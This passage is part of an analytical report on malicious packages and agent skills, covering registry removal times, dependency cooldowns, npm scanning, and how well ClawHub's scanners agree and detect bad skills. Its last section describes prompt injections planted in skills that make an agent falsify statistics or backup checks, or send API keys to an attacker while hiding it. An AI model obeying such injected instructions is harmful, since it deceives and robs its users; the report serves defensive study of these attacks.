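Such packages can last far longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole Amazon cloud credentials, stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, and was downloaded 37,100 times. At LiteLLM's average download rate, its malicious versions reached that number in about 47 minutes. Longer survival therefore doesn't always mean more victims, but it gives an attacker years to reach a particular one.

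Some malware also goes unnoticed until someone runs a new detector. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a three-month trial in which its detector found 219 malicious packages on PyPI, which confirmed and removed them after they were reported. Users had downloaded them 39,420 times, an average of 180 times per package. The detector took about 34 seconds per package, so slow analysis doesn't explain why these packages had stayed online.

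Every median removal time in this field excludes packages that nobody has found, because they haven't been removed yet. Including them could only make the medians longer.

### How much faster detection has become

*Backstabber's Knife Collection*, a 2020 study by Ohm and colleagues, covers 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby registry. On average, a package had been available for 209 days before anyone publicly reported it.

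The 209-day and 3.1-hour figures are not directly comparable. The older figure is a mean, which a few packages that lasted for years can raise a lot, while the newer one is a median. The figures also cover different kinds of packages. Many in the older collection were new packages with names resembling popular ones, which attract less attention than a hijacked axios.

Still, detection has improved. In 2024, PyPI added a button for reporting malware, and security companies now compete to find it. *IntelliRadar* (2024) describes a platform that collects public reports of malicious packages. The platform recorded about 4,500 npm packages and 549 PyPI packages on the day they were released.

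The same study shows how much measured survival time can depend on the choice of database. The platform had recorded 5,196 malicious PyPI packages more than a week before Snyk added them to its database. Dating detection by Snyk's entries would make those packages appear to survive at least a week longer, even though users' exposure was the same.

### VirusTotal's record with packages

The clearest evidence on how quickly VirusTotal detects malicious packages is a single snapshot. In July 2022, *Towards the Detection of Malicious Java Packages* (2022) submitted 2,886 known malicious packages to VirusTotal from a later version of Ohm and colleagues' collection. On average, only 6% of the engines recognised a package as malicious, 72% examined it and found nothing, and about 21% didn't support the file format.

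A snapshot shows whether any engine has flagged a package yet, but not when the first one did. No engine had flagged 278 of the packages, even though they had been reported more than two years earlier. Their detection time on VirusTotal was therefore over two years and still growing, although the registry may have removed them within a few hours.

One reason is that npm malware can closely resemble ordinary software. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) notes that malicious and harmless packages call the same operating system functions, for example to send data or start another program. The study also examines why machine-learning detectors get worse over time, so a detector that did well in 2022 may not do well today.

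VirusTotal has added Code Insight since that snapshot, so the 6% isn't a reliable estimate of its current performance. The figure does show that engines don't automatically detect malware once it has been publicly reported.

In a 2020 study, Zhu and colleagues collected daily verdicts from 65 VirusTotal engines on more than 14,000 files for over a year, and found that individual engines often changed their verdicts and sometimes changed them back. Requiring several engines to agree gave steadier results, but some engines' verdicts tended to be correlated, so five detections can be weaker evidence than five independent verdicts.

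A registry that acts on these verdicts has to choose how many to require before it blocks a package. Suppose engines flag a package on days 1, 3, 3, 6 and 9. The registry would block it on day 1 if it requires one detection, day 3 if it requires three, and day 9 if it requires five. If the first engine withdraws its verdict on day 2, a registry that requires three detections has to wait until day 6. Requiring more detections would block fewer harmless packages, but VirusTotal time would not show the added delay because it ends at the first detection.

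### What removal leaves behind

Clean-up time is the hardest of the four to measure because nobody can see every user's machine. The axios malware made it even harder. *Supply-Chain Compromise of axios npm Package* (Desimone, 2026) explains that the installer deleted itself and replaced its package's description file with a clean one. A user who checked the folder afterwards would have found nothing suspicious, even though the trojan was still on the machine.

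Copies of malicious packages also survive on mirrors, servers that duplicate a registry for faster or local access. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found that more than 72% of reported malicious packages remained on mirrors for an extended period after discovery. In 2026, *Cutting the Gordian Knot* counted more than 4,500 malicious packages on major PyPI mirrors.

Stolen credentials can still work after every copy of the malware has been removed. GitGuardian traces an attack on the security tool Trivy to credentials that its developer had not fully secured after an earlier breach. A token exposed through Trivy then let attackers publish the malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx versions.

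In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub, which runs npm, announced a seven-day limit on one kind of publishing token. A stolen token of that kind would expire within a week even if nobody noticed the theft.

### Waiting before installing a release

If most malicious releases disappear within days, a user can avoid them by installing only older releases. In this approach, called a dependency cooldown, the user sets a minimum age, such as three days, and the software ignores anything newer. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) credits William Woodruff with making the case for the idea in November 2025.

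Santos-Grueiro calculated how many of the 41 malicious releases a cooldown would have kept out:

| Minimum age | Releases kept out, of 41 |
|---|---:|
| 1 day | 36 |
| 3 days | 40 |
| 7 days | 40 |

Santos-Grueiro tested waits of one day and seven days. The three-day figure is inferred from the longest known removal time, 2.5 days, which means a three-day wait would have avoided every release except the one with no known removal time. In this sample, waiting a week was no safer than waiting three days. A longer wait could still help against attacks that take longer to discover, which a sample of well-known attacks probably underrepresents.

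These results assume that the package manager always enforces the cooldown. By default, pnpm now has a one-day cooldown, but it installs a newer release if no older one meets the project's requirements. Users who want strict enforcement have to set the cooldown explicitly.

Few projects used cooldowns while they were optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used GitHub's Dependabot. Of these, 135 (9%) adopted its cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026. Among the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% set it to seven days. The study didn't test whether the delay prevented any attacks.

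Since July 2026, according to GitHub, Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing an ordinary update, though it still proposes security updates immediately. This default will probably protect more projects than advice would, because it also covers projects whose owners have never heard of cooldowns.

Without that exemption, a cooldown would also hold back urgent fixes. PyPI therefore recommends pairing cooldowns with a tool that checks for known vulnerabilities.

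Developers can also combine a short wait with a check of how a release reached the registry. Many projects publish through an automated process that leaves a signed record, and an attacker with only a stolen token may not produce one. An optional pnpm setting blocks a release if its records are weaker than those of an earlier release. In Santos-Grueiro's sample, this setting flagged all five releases that a one-day cooldown would have let through, so the two together would have stopped all 41.

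With the setting on, however, the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages failed to install, 14 of them because of one legitimate security fix. Attackers could also have gotten 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the check by adding the missing records, but they had little reason to do so while few people used the check.

### If everyone waited

A cooldown protects a user only if somebody else identifies the malware before the cooldown ends. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a delay doesn't detect malicious behaviour and does little against malicious code that is still undetected when the delay ends.

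*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* goes further and calls the practice unfair because it makes people without a cooldown into unpaid testers. They get hacked, everyone else hears about it, and the registry removes the package before the cautious users install it. It argues that if everyone waited three days, nobody would get hacked until the fourth day, so the malware would not be discovered until then.

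Replying in a discussion that carlana started about *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Woodruff accepts that cooldowns are a form of free-riding, but says that people who use them free-ride on security companies, which have a financial interest in finding malware quickly. These companies scan new packages whether or not anyone installs them.

There is good evidence that scanners can detect malicious packages at the scale of a registry. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a trial in which a detector scanned 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms. That is fewer than five alerts a day, which one person could check in a morning. The trial doesn't establish how many malicious packages the detector missed.

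Woodruff cites LiteLLM as an attack that scanning companies found without relying on victims, but accounts from PyPI and GitGuardian leave it unclear who noticed first. PyPI credits 13 reports from "concerned users", and GitGuardian describes a company that discovered its infection because a machine was under unusual load.

Axios is a much better example of detection that didn't depend on people being hacked. Scanners flagged plain-crypto-js at 00:05, before any version of axios depended on it, so hardly anyone had a reason to install it yet.

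So the objection fails for malware that scanners recognise, which includes most of the hijacked releases recorded recently, but it holds for the rest. A scanner may well miss a program that waits two weeks before doing anything or runs only on machines in one country, and the people most likely to notice it are its victims. With a universal three-day cooldown, they would discover the malware about three days later, and the delay would not prevent any of the harm.

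Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* warns that patient attackers may delay their malware until the waiting period is over, and that malicious code takes longer to discover if it doesn't run during installation. Datadog also calculates that even a 12-hour cooldown would have been enough against the axios attack. Cooldowns may have worked so far largely because attackers had no reason to wait.

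### Making the registry wait

The free-rider article proposes an upload queue. The registry would hold each new release for some days before offering it to anyone, so that scanners and volunteers could examine it first. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing collection. A queue would also protect people who have never configured a cooldown, and warn maintainers about releases that somebody else published in their name.

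npm now has a very short queue. In GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), the company announced on 28 July that npm would scan packages before anyone could install them. The delay is typically about five minutes and can reach 15 or more. Depending on the result, npm publishes the package, blocks it, or holds it for manual review.

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* supports scanning packages before they are published but questions how well the scanner will work. GitHub said in April that it already scanned every npm version and that a person confirmed each detection before it acted. It also said that hundreds of newly published packages contained malicious code every day. OpenSourceMalware argues that people can't review that many detections in five minutes, so npm must have automated its decisions,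 despite its earlier worry about blocking legitimate packages.

That argument doesn't account for the third outcome, in which a suspicious package is held for a reviewer. Five minutes is the typical wait for all packages, and most are harmless, so the suspicious ones can be held as long as necessary without affecting that figure. OpenSourceMalware makes a stronger case when it points out that GitHub has published no detection rate, and that five minutes is little time to run a package and watch what it does.

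The axios attack gives some idea of what scanning before publication could achieve. Socket's scanner flagged plain-crypto-js in about six minutes, but the package was already public, and three hours of infections followed. If npm's scanner does equally well before publication, npm can hold a package like that before anyone installs it, and a hijacked axios would then depend on an unavailable package.

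Since June 2026, GitHub has also slowed account takeovers by blocking high-impact npm accounts from publishing for 72 hours after their email address changes. The axios attacker had changed the maintainer's email address, so this rule could have stopped the attack before any scanner was involved.

### Which findings apply to skills

Some of this record applies directly to skills, because skills install packages. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a January 2026 demonstration in which a harmless script named a Python package without specifying a version. When a reviewer read the skill, the package could be harmless or not yet exist. If the attacker later published a malicious version, the script would fetch it on its next run, with no change to the skill's files.

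A package cooldown would give PyPI and the security companies time to catch the malicious version. The tool in the demonstration, uv, can do this by ignoring packages newer than a chosen age. Specifying an exact version in the script would prevent the switch altogether.

Agents also install packages on their own initiative. In the LiteLLM infection that GitGuardian investigated, an AI coding agent decided to update a project's dependencies, and the update installed the malware. GitGuardian recommends setting a cooldown in every package manager on the machine, including those the owner never uses, because an agent may use one of them.

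A cooldown for skills is less promising at present. In the Paperclip campaign, defenders spotted the attacker's PyPI packages in under two hours, but the altered skills stayed up for 22 days. Someone who waited seven days before installing an altered skill could still have been infected during the remaining 15. The skill omnicogg stayed on ClawHub far longer than any waiting period users would accept.

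Part of the difference is probably that packages have received more attention, though more companies now scan skills than at the start of 2026. Malicious packages are also easier to detect by running them. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% of the malicious packages attacked during installation, so a scanner could install one in a sandbox and observe what it did. Installing a skill doesn't expose an attack this way, because the skill does nothing until an agent reads it.

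That advantage may shrink for packages too. GitHub says that npm version 12 turns off installation scripts by default. Attackers favour these scripts, and some will presumably switch to code that runs later, which by Datadog's reasoning will take longer to find.

A cooldown also counts from a skill's release date, even when the skill, like AIR's test skill, takes its instructions from a web page that can change later. A seven-day cooldown would have allowed AIR's skill even if the page had become harmful an hour earlier.

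The known detection times for skills come from individual investigations. Researchers often picked those skills because they had stayed up or got past a scanner, so a median calculated from them would greatly overstate the typical delay. The large study by Koc and colleagues records three scanners' results as of one day in May 2026, but not how long each scanner took. ClawHub could measure the delay by comparing each publication time in its version records with the times of the first alert and the block, then publish the median and the slowest cases.

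## Three scanners compared on the same registry

Koc and colleagues' snapshot from 31 May 2026 contains the results of three scanners for the same 67,453 skills. The researchers say nobody had published such data for agent skills at this scale before.

The scanners were VirusTotal, ClawHub's static analysis and SkillSpector. Static analysis searches a skill's files for fixed patterns, such as risky commands or exposed passwords. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, looks mainly for risky instructions and excessive permissions. The researchers counted a skill as flagged if a scanner marked it suspicious or malicious. They counted missing, stale and failed results as no flag.

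| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
|---|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.75% |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 6.57% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.71% |

The three scanners flagged 35,600 skills (52.8%) between them, but only 468 (0.69%) were flagged by all three. Most of the flagged skills (81.9%) were flagged by only one scanner.

These counts don't show which scanner was right. Xiong and Zhang, of Monash University, tested this on a much smaller set of skills that two people judged by hand.

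### How SkillSpector scores a skill

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* describes a scanner that looks for 64 patterns in 16 categories, from hidden instructions to missing permission declarations. The scanner first matches fixed patterns and traces how data moves through the code. An optional second stage uses a language model to filter out findings that look mistaken in context.

Each remaining finding adds 50 points if it is critical, 25 if high, 10 if medium and 5 if low. SkillSpector multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill includes executable scripts. It advises against installing the skill if the score is above 50.

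Suppose the meeting-notes skill had a script that read the user's calendar password and started another program. Those could count as two high-severity findings, giving a score of 2 × 25 × 1.3 = 65 and the advice "do not install", even if the user wanted the script to do both. If the language model discarded one finding, the score would drop to 32.5 and the advice would change to "caution".

SkillSpector's most common category in the ClawHub snapshot was permissions, with 9,641 skills. It covers skills that exceed their declared permissions and skills that declare none. The permission field in the skill format is experimental, so leaving it out is hardly suspicious.

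### How much the flags overlap

Koc and colleagues measured the overlap in two ways. One is the Jaccard index, the number of skills that both scanners flagged divided by the number that at least one of them flagged. It equals 1 when the scanners flag exactly the same skills. VirusTotal and static analysis flagged 586 of the same skills, and at least one of them flagged 9,073, so their index is 586/9,073 = 0.065.

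| Pair | Both flagged | Expected by chance | Jaccard index | Highest possible index | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 343 | 0.065 | 0.85 | 0.054 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 0.094 | 0.16 | 0.045 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 0.104 | 0.13 | 0.082 |

The chance and maximum columns, calculated from the published counts, help interpret the low Jaccard values. SkillSpector flagged over six times as many skills as VirusTotal, so their index would have been only 0.16 even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did. Static analysis and SkillSpector came fairly close to their maximum, because SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis did. But SkillSpector flagged nearly half of the registry, so it would have flagged about half of those skills by chance.

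Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

VirusTotal and static analysis gave the same answer for 87.42% of skills, mostly because neither flagged them. Two unrelated scanners with these flag rates would agree on 86.70%, so the two agree barely more often than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.8742 − 0.8670) / (1 − 0.8670) = 0.054.

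The 81.9% figure mostly reflects how many skills SkillSpector flags. Of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged, SkillSpector flagged 26,527. Another scanner also flagged 65% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged and 82% of those that static analysis flagged.

The researchers attribute the low overlap to differences in what the tools inspect. VirusTotal concentrates on files and reputation, while SkillSpector concentrates on instructions and authority. This probably explains much of the low overlap, but scanners that make many random mistakes would also overlap very little.

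SkillSpector's verdicts are partly random. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) ran it three times on the same skills, with the same language model and settings. Its verdict changed between runs for 57.4% of the skills in the least stable of seven test sets, and for 11.7% in the most stable. A scanner whose verdicts often change between runs can't agree closely with a different scanner. ClawHub may run SkillSpector with another model, so its verdicts there could be more or less stable.

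Low overlap also occurs outside ClawHub. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them. Of those, 72% had flags from only one scanner, and just 33 skills had flags from all five.

### Why ClawHub's verdicts can't settle the matter

Each skill in the snapshot also has a final verdict from ClawScan, ClawHub's own language-model review. The percentages below show what share of the skills with each verdict a given scanner flagged.

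| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan ruled malicious. ClawScan had the scanners' results when it reached its verdicts, so this 73% is not an independent measure of how many malicious skills VirusTotal catches. If an engine recognised a password stealer in a bundle, that detection was strong evidence for a malicious verdict. A malicious skill that neither ClawScan nor the scanners recognised would be listed as "clean", and VirusTotal's failure to flag it would count as correct.

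Koc and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and call the verdicts a "silver standard", meaning useful automated labels that no person has confirmed. They studied disagreement partly because measuring it doesn't require the verdicts to be right.

ClawScan didn't simply copy VirusTotal, though. Of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged, ClawScan ruled 35% clean, 62% suspicious and only 3% malicious.

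SkillSpector flagged 14 of the 206 malicious skills, a far lower rate than among clean skills. The researchers say this is because the evidence in these cases was mostly in bundled code and in the publisher's record, which SkillSpector doesn't fully cover.

Missing results may be another reason, because SkillSpector had no usable status for 1,247 skills and the study counts those as unflagged. OpenClaw's documentation from mid-May doesn't yet list SkillSpector among ClawScan's inputs, so ClawHub may have condemned many of the 206 before it started using the scanner. In tests by Yang and colleagues, SkillSpector caught between 69% and 94% of 886 malicious skills, depending on which language model it used. The 6.8% is therefore weak evidence that SkillSpector can't recognise malicious skills.

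The "malicious" label also covers more than malware. One of the skills, a browser automation tool called browse, openly advertised ways to evade websites' bot detection. ClawHub can reasonably refuse to distribute it, but it doesn't target its users, so there is no particular reason for an antivirus engine to flag it. No scanner flagged 50 of the 206 skills. For those, ClawScan had relied on their source, metadata and moderation history.

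### What human reviewers found

Xiong and Zhang avoided the circularity by comparing ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. They started from 61,990 skills with usable results from three scanners and kept only the 276 whose current files exactly matched archived copies from March. Of these, 122 had been flagged by at least one scanner and 154 by none.

The researchers sampled 180 of the 276 skills, 80 from the flagged group and 100 from the unflagged group. Two reviewers, with seven and five years' experience, labelled every sampled skill independently and without seeing the scanners' output. They settled their disagreements by discussion and decided that 69 skills deserved a flag and 111 didn't. The researchers weighted the results to represent all 276.

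This comparison replaced SkillSpector with a scanner that the study describes only as LLM-based. The scanner is probably ClawScan, because the number of skills it flagged in June (22,863) is closer to ClawScan's May total than to SkillSpector's.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
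| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

Sensitivity is the share of flag-worthy skills that the scanner flagged. Specificity is the share of acceptable skills that it did not flag, and precision is the share of its flags that the reviewers agreed with.

VirusTotal flagged a quarter of the skills that deserved a flag, and 51% of its flags were justified. Random flagging would have been right about 39% of the time, because about 39% of the pool deserved a flag. VirusTotal did only modestly better than that, and the margin of error on its 51% (39% to 63%) extends down to the random rate.

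The reviewers flagged malware and any other definite concern that a person ought to review, including risks to privacy, integrity or money. A skill that stores a password carelessly could deserve a flag, but antivirus companies don't build their engines to find that. The 25.11% therefore isn't the share of malware that VirusTotal catches, which could be much higher. The study gives no separate count of malicious skills.

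By the same definition, 24.16% by weight of the skills that no scanner had flagged deserved a flag, or about 37 of the 154. A user who installed four of these skills because all three scanners had found nothing would, on average, get about one with a problem worth reviewing. Most of those problems were probably poor security or poor disclosure rather than attacks.

The pool is also an unusual sample. It makes up less than half a percent of the skills the researchers started from, and nobody had updated any skill in the pool for at least three months. VirusTotal had flagged about 19% of the pool, compared with 7% to 8% of the registry.

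### Precision when bad skills are rare

Precision depends on the scanner and also on the base rate, the share of skills that deserve a flag in the first place:

**precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]**

The top line counts correct flags, and the bottom line adds the false ones. Solving the formula for the base rate with VirusTotal's figures gives 38.8%, and the language-model scanner's figures give the same answer. Now suppose VirusTotal keeps its measured sensitivity and specificity and scans 10,000 skills:

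| | 39% deserve a flag | 1% deserve a flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skills deserving a flag | 3,900 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 979 | 25 |
| False alarms | 943 | 1,531 |
| Precision | 51% | 1.6% |

The scanner is equally good in both columns, but at the lower base rate there are far more acceptable skills for it to flag by mistake. A moderator would read about 62 flagged skills to find one that deserved the flag.

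A base rate of 1% is a reasonable illustration if the target is malware. ClawScan classified 0.3% of ClawHub's skills as malicious in May, though nobody knows the true share.

The 1.6% precision estimate is too low for ClawHub. It implies that VirusTotal would flag more than 15% of all skills, but it flagged 7.75%, so its specificity across the registry must be higher than in the Monash pool. Using the real flag rate gives a precision of 0.2511 × 1% / 7.75%, or about 3.2%. Even if VirusTotal caught every bad skill, its precision at a 1% base rate couldn't exceed 1% / 7.75%, or about 13%, so at least 87% of its flags would be false alarms.

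The same arithmetic applies to the precision of about 87% that NVIDIA gives for SkillSpector with its language-model stage. Yang and colleagues measured a precision of 86% to 94% on a test set where 60% of the skills were malicious. At the error rates they found, SkillSpector's precision would be between 4% and 9% if only 1% of skills were malicious.

A scanner needs an extremely low false-alarm rate to block skills without human review. ClawHub's static engine may have one. In the same tests, Yang and colleagues counted only its "malicious" verdicts, and it gave that verdict to none of the 591 harmless skills and only 7.4% of the malicious ones. Zero errors in 591 is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. At that rate, if 1% of skills were malicious, most of the skills it blocked would be harmless.

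### Why VirusTotal flagged 36% of skills in March

In a study from March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues collected VirusTotal results for 12,213 ClawHub skills and found that 4,421 (36.20%) had failed. Less than three months later, VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of a much larger registry.

The most likely explanation is that the "VirusTotal" result on ClawHub changed in meaning. In March it almost certainly included Code Insight's verdicts, but by June ClawHub mainly showed counts of antivirus engines.

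The best evidence comes from ClawHub's own pages. ClawHub's *VirusTotal security* (2026) shows a 30 April scan of ClawGuard, a skill that keeps OpenClaw running. The verdict is "suspicious", and the page gives its source as "palm", ClawHub's label for Code Insight. The explanation below is a paragraph of language-model analysis with no engine counts. The VirusTotal pages for two other skills scanned that day, Openclaw Security and agent-security-skill-scanner, also give "palm" as the source, both for benign verdicts.

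These pages postdate the March study, but ClawHub had relied on Code Insight's verdicts since February, according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*. ClawHub is unlikely to have dropped those verdicts in March and restored them by the end of April.

In a June copy of ClawHub's documentation, by contrast, the VirusTotal section summarises engine results, such as "62/62 vendors flagged this skill as clean". Koc and colleagues likewise describe VirusTotal's contribution as detections by engines and reputation services.

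The other March results fit this explanation. ClawHub's own language-model scanner flagged 41.93% of skills, and the researchers' analysis with GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8%. VirusTotal's 36.20% is close to both, as we would expect if it also came from a language model.

Growth alone is a poor explanation. If all 4,421 skills had kept their flags until 31 May, only 804 of the roughly 55,000 others could have been flagged. That is a rate of 1.5%, about one twenty-fifth of the rate among the older skills. ClawHub removed some skills in between, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

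So the fall from 36.20% to 7.75% doesn't show that ClawHub became safer or that the engines got worse. The change also may not have been complete by the end of May. Some older skills may have kept a Code Insight verdict, which might be why VirusTotal flagged so much of the Monash pool, where every skill dated from March or earlier. If so, the Monash figures for VirusTotal partly measure Code Insight.

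### False alarms on legitimate skills

A language model can flag a skill even when it finds that the skill's behaviour matches its stated purpose. The ClawGuard skill, for example, installs a background service that edits OpenClaw's settings, restarts OpenClaw and sends status messages. Code Insight's analysis described these powers as "aligned with the stated watchdog purpose" but still classified the skill as suspicious, because an attacker who gained control of the agent could misuse them.

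That is a sensible warning about risk, but it isn't evidence that the author meant harm. Whether it was a false alarm depends on what users take "suspicious" to mean.

SkillSpector's scores can be even harder to interpret. A skill called granola copies meeting notes to the user's computer through an existing login, and describes this openly. ClawScan rated it clean, while SkillSpector gave it 100 points. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, since the SkillSpector score describes the access a user is accepting. But 100 points on NVIDIA's scale means "do not install", which is bad advice for someone who wants their notes copied.

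Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector reports for 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that 45.8% of the reports advised against installation. At ten minutes per skill, a moderator would need about 5,500 hours to review the skills SkillSpector flagged in the May snapshot, and about 870 hours for those VirusTotal flagged. Users will probably start to ignore a warning that appears on nearly half of all skills.

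To find out what causes such mistakes, Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had led scanners to block harmless skills. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials or local settings. One scanner blocked clawcall, a phone-call service, because the skill sent an access key to the company that had issued it, which is how users normally log in to such a service.

Another 10% of the findings concerned text that sounded like an instruction to the agent. One skill contained the line "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3", and a scanner flagged it as an attempt to get around the user's control, though phase 3 was only the next step of an ordinary procedure. Skills consist largely of instructions, so a scanner that treats commanding language as a warning sign will raise many false alarms.

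Some of SkillSpector's categories also do little to separate clean skills from suspicious ones. It reported possible data theft in 1,196 clean skills (2.9%) and 996 suspicious ones (3.9%). Dangerous code execution is much more informative, as it was reported in 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

Scanners may do better with more context. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 flagged skills from outside ClawHub and had a language model compare each with the README and a few code files of the GitHub project it came from. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers also reviewed 18 of the projects by hand and found all of them harmless. That result would be plausible even if as many as 15% of the projects were harmful, so the manual review is far too small to confirm the 0.52% figure.

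An attacker can also supply a convincing context. The person behind the Paperclip campaign copied a real project, and its code and documentation would have matched the skills very well.

Better instructions can also help a scanner. After studying the mistakes, Yang and colleagues rewrote the prompt of skill-vetter, a community scanner in which a language model reviews the whole skill. In one test with GPT-5.4, average false alarms among 150 harmless skills fell from 66 to 9, and missed malicious skills fell from 11 to 6. The other two models improved less on that test set. Misses rose slightly in three of the nine combinations of model and test set.

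### Whether combining scanners helps

A registry with three scanners could act on a flag from any one scanner or wait until several agree. The May snapshot gives some idea of what each rule would do on ClawHub. The last two maximums follow from the published totals.

| Rule | Skills flagged | Of the 206 ruled malicious |
|---|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal alone | 5,225 | 150 |
| VirusTotal or static analysis | 9,073 | 154 |
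| Any of the three | 35,600 | 156 |
| At least two of the three | 6,447 | at most 34 |
| All three | 468 | at most 14 |

Adding the other two scanners to VirusTotal catches six more malicious skills but produces 30,375 more flags. Requiring two scanners to agree is even worse, since it flags more skills than VirusTotal alone but finds less than a quarter as many of the malicious ones, most of which only VirusTotal had flagged. The circular verdicts favour VirusTotal, so the table probably undervalues the other scanners, but it still gives clear reason not to use a simple majority vote.

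The Monash data avoid that bias and show the same pattern. The published rates imply that the language-model scanner found about 65 of the pool's 107 skills that deserved a flag, with about 32 false alarms. Acting on a flag from any of the three scanners would have found about 70, with about 52 false alarms. Using all three therefore raises sensitivity from 61% to 65% but lowers precision from 67% to 57%.

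Combining methods works better when one of them can review the other's findings. SkillSpector's language model can discard a finding from the fixed patterns, whereas in Cisco's skill-scanner, the language model can only add findings or make them more severe. Yang and colleagues tested both designs with three models:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cisco, fixed patterns only | 36% | 12% |
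| Cisco, with a language model | 88–95% | 17–18% |
| SkillSpector, fixed patterns only | 52% | 17% |
| SkillSpector, with a language model | 69–94% | 7–22% |

With two of the three language models, SkillSpector caught more malicious skills and raised fewer false alarms than its fixed patterns did alone. With GPT-5.4 it caught the most, but false alarms rose to 22%. In 109 cases across the three models, the language model discarded findings and let through a malicious skill that the fixed patterns would have blocked.

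A different kind of evidence can also make a scanner more accurate. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a language-model reviewer that read only the skill raised 21 false alarms. Adding static analysis results cut these to three, but the reviewer then caught only 35% of the malicious skills. When evidence from running the skill replaced the static analysis results, it caught 79% and raised five false alarms. With both, it caught 85% and again raised five false alarms.

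These tests were small, but they support Koc and colleagues' view that running a skill in a sandbox gives the most accurate signal. They also consider this expensive and difficult to do for a whole registry. ClawHub could save money by running only the skills that a cheaper scanner had flagged, but it would then never run the unflagged ones. In the Monash pool, about a quarter of the unflagged skills deserved a flag.

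## Whether scanners detect harmful instructions in plain language

The reviewers in the Monash study flagged careless password storage and poor disclosure as well as malware, so their results don't show how well a scanner detects instructions written to harm the user. In studies that test this more directly, scanners that match fixed patterns seem to detect injected instructions mainly when attackers reuse text or leave a technical trace. Language models detect many more, but the skill's text can mislead them. There is little evidence on how well VirusTotal's antivirus engines detect such instructions.

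### The argument against signatures

OpenClaw warned in February that a malware database won't contain a carefully written injection. The argument behind the warning has three premises:

1. A signature has to match something that stays the same from one attack to the next.
2. An attacker can word the same instruction in countless ways.
3. Words that do harm in one skill can be harmless in another.

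The meeting-notes skill makes the second premise easy to check. Suppose an attacker's instruction to send the notes to a stranger has five parts: when to send them, what to send, how, to whom, and the stated reason. If each part can be phrased in ten ways, the instruction has 10^5 = 100,000 versions, not counting translations or changes in word order. Attackers rewrite programs too, but a small mistake can stop a program from running, whereas an agent will usually understand a clumsy sentence.

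However, stolen notes have to go somewhere the attacker can read them. All 100,000 versions could contain the same address, and a signature for that address would match every one of them. Instructions to steal data therefore often contain something a signature can match, at least until the attacker sets up a new address.

Some injections involve no suspicious command or attacker's server, so a signature would have to match the wording itself. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes a skill for looking up World Health Organization statistics. One line makes the agent report a malaria incidence of zero in Nigeria, whatever the data show. *SkillSecurer* (2026) includes a similar test case, in which a skill checks whether backups can be restored. The planted text makes the agent falsify the result of a failed check, so the user would discover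 the broken backup only in an emergency.

### Attackers reuse their wording

Many attackers reuse text across skills, though they could write a new sentence for each one. VirusTotal found seven skills with the same download command and fourteen that ended with a comment registering the agent with an outside hub. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues identified at least one party that used a program to produce more than 40 malicious skills from a single pattern. Attackers also republished the same skill under new names and accounts.

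A signature written for the first of these skills could catch the rest, but somebody has to write it, and one case suggests this can take a long time.

*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, May 2026) described a skill file that contained instructions for the agent to send the user's API keys to an outside server. The instructions presented the theft as "maintenance" and included an order not to mention it, on the grounds that doing so might cause confusion about the security process. No engine had detected the file in nearly two months. That October, VirusTotal quoted the same excuse, almost word for word, from four skills all named api-helper.

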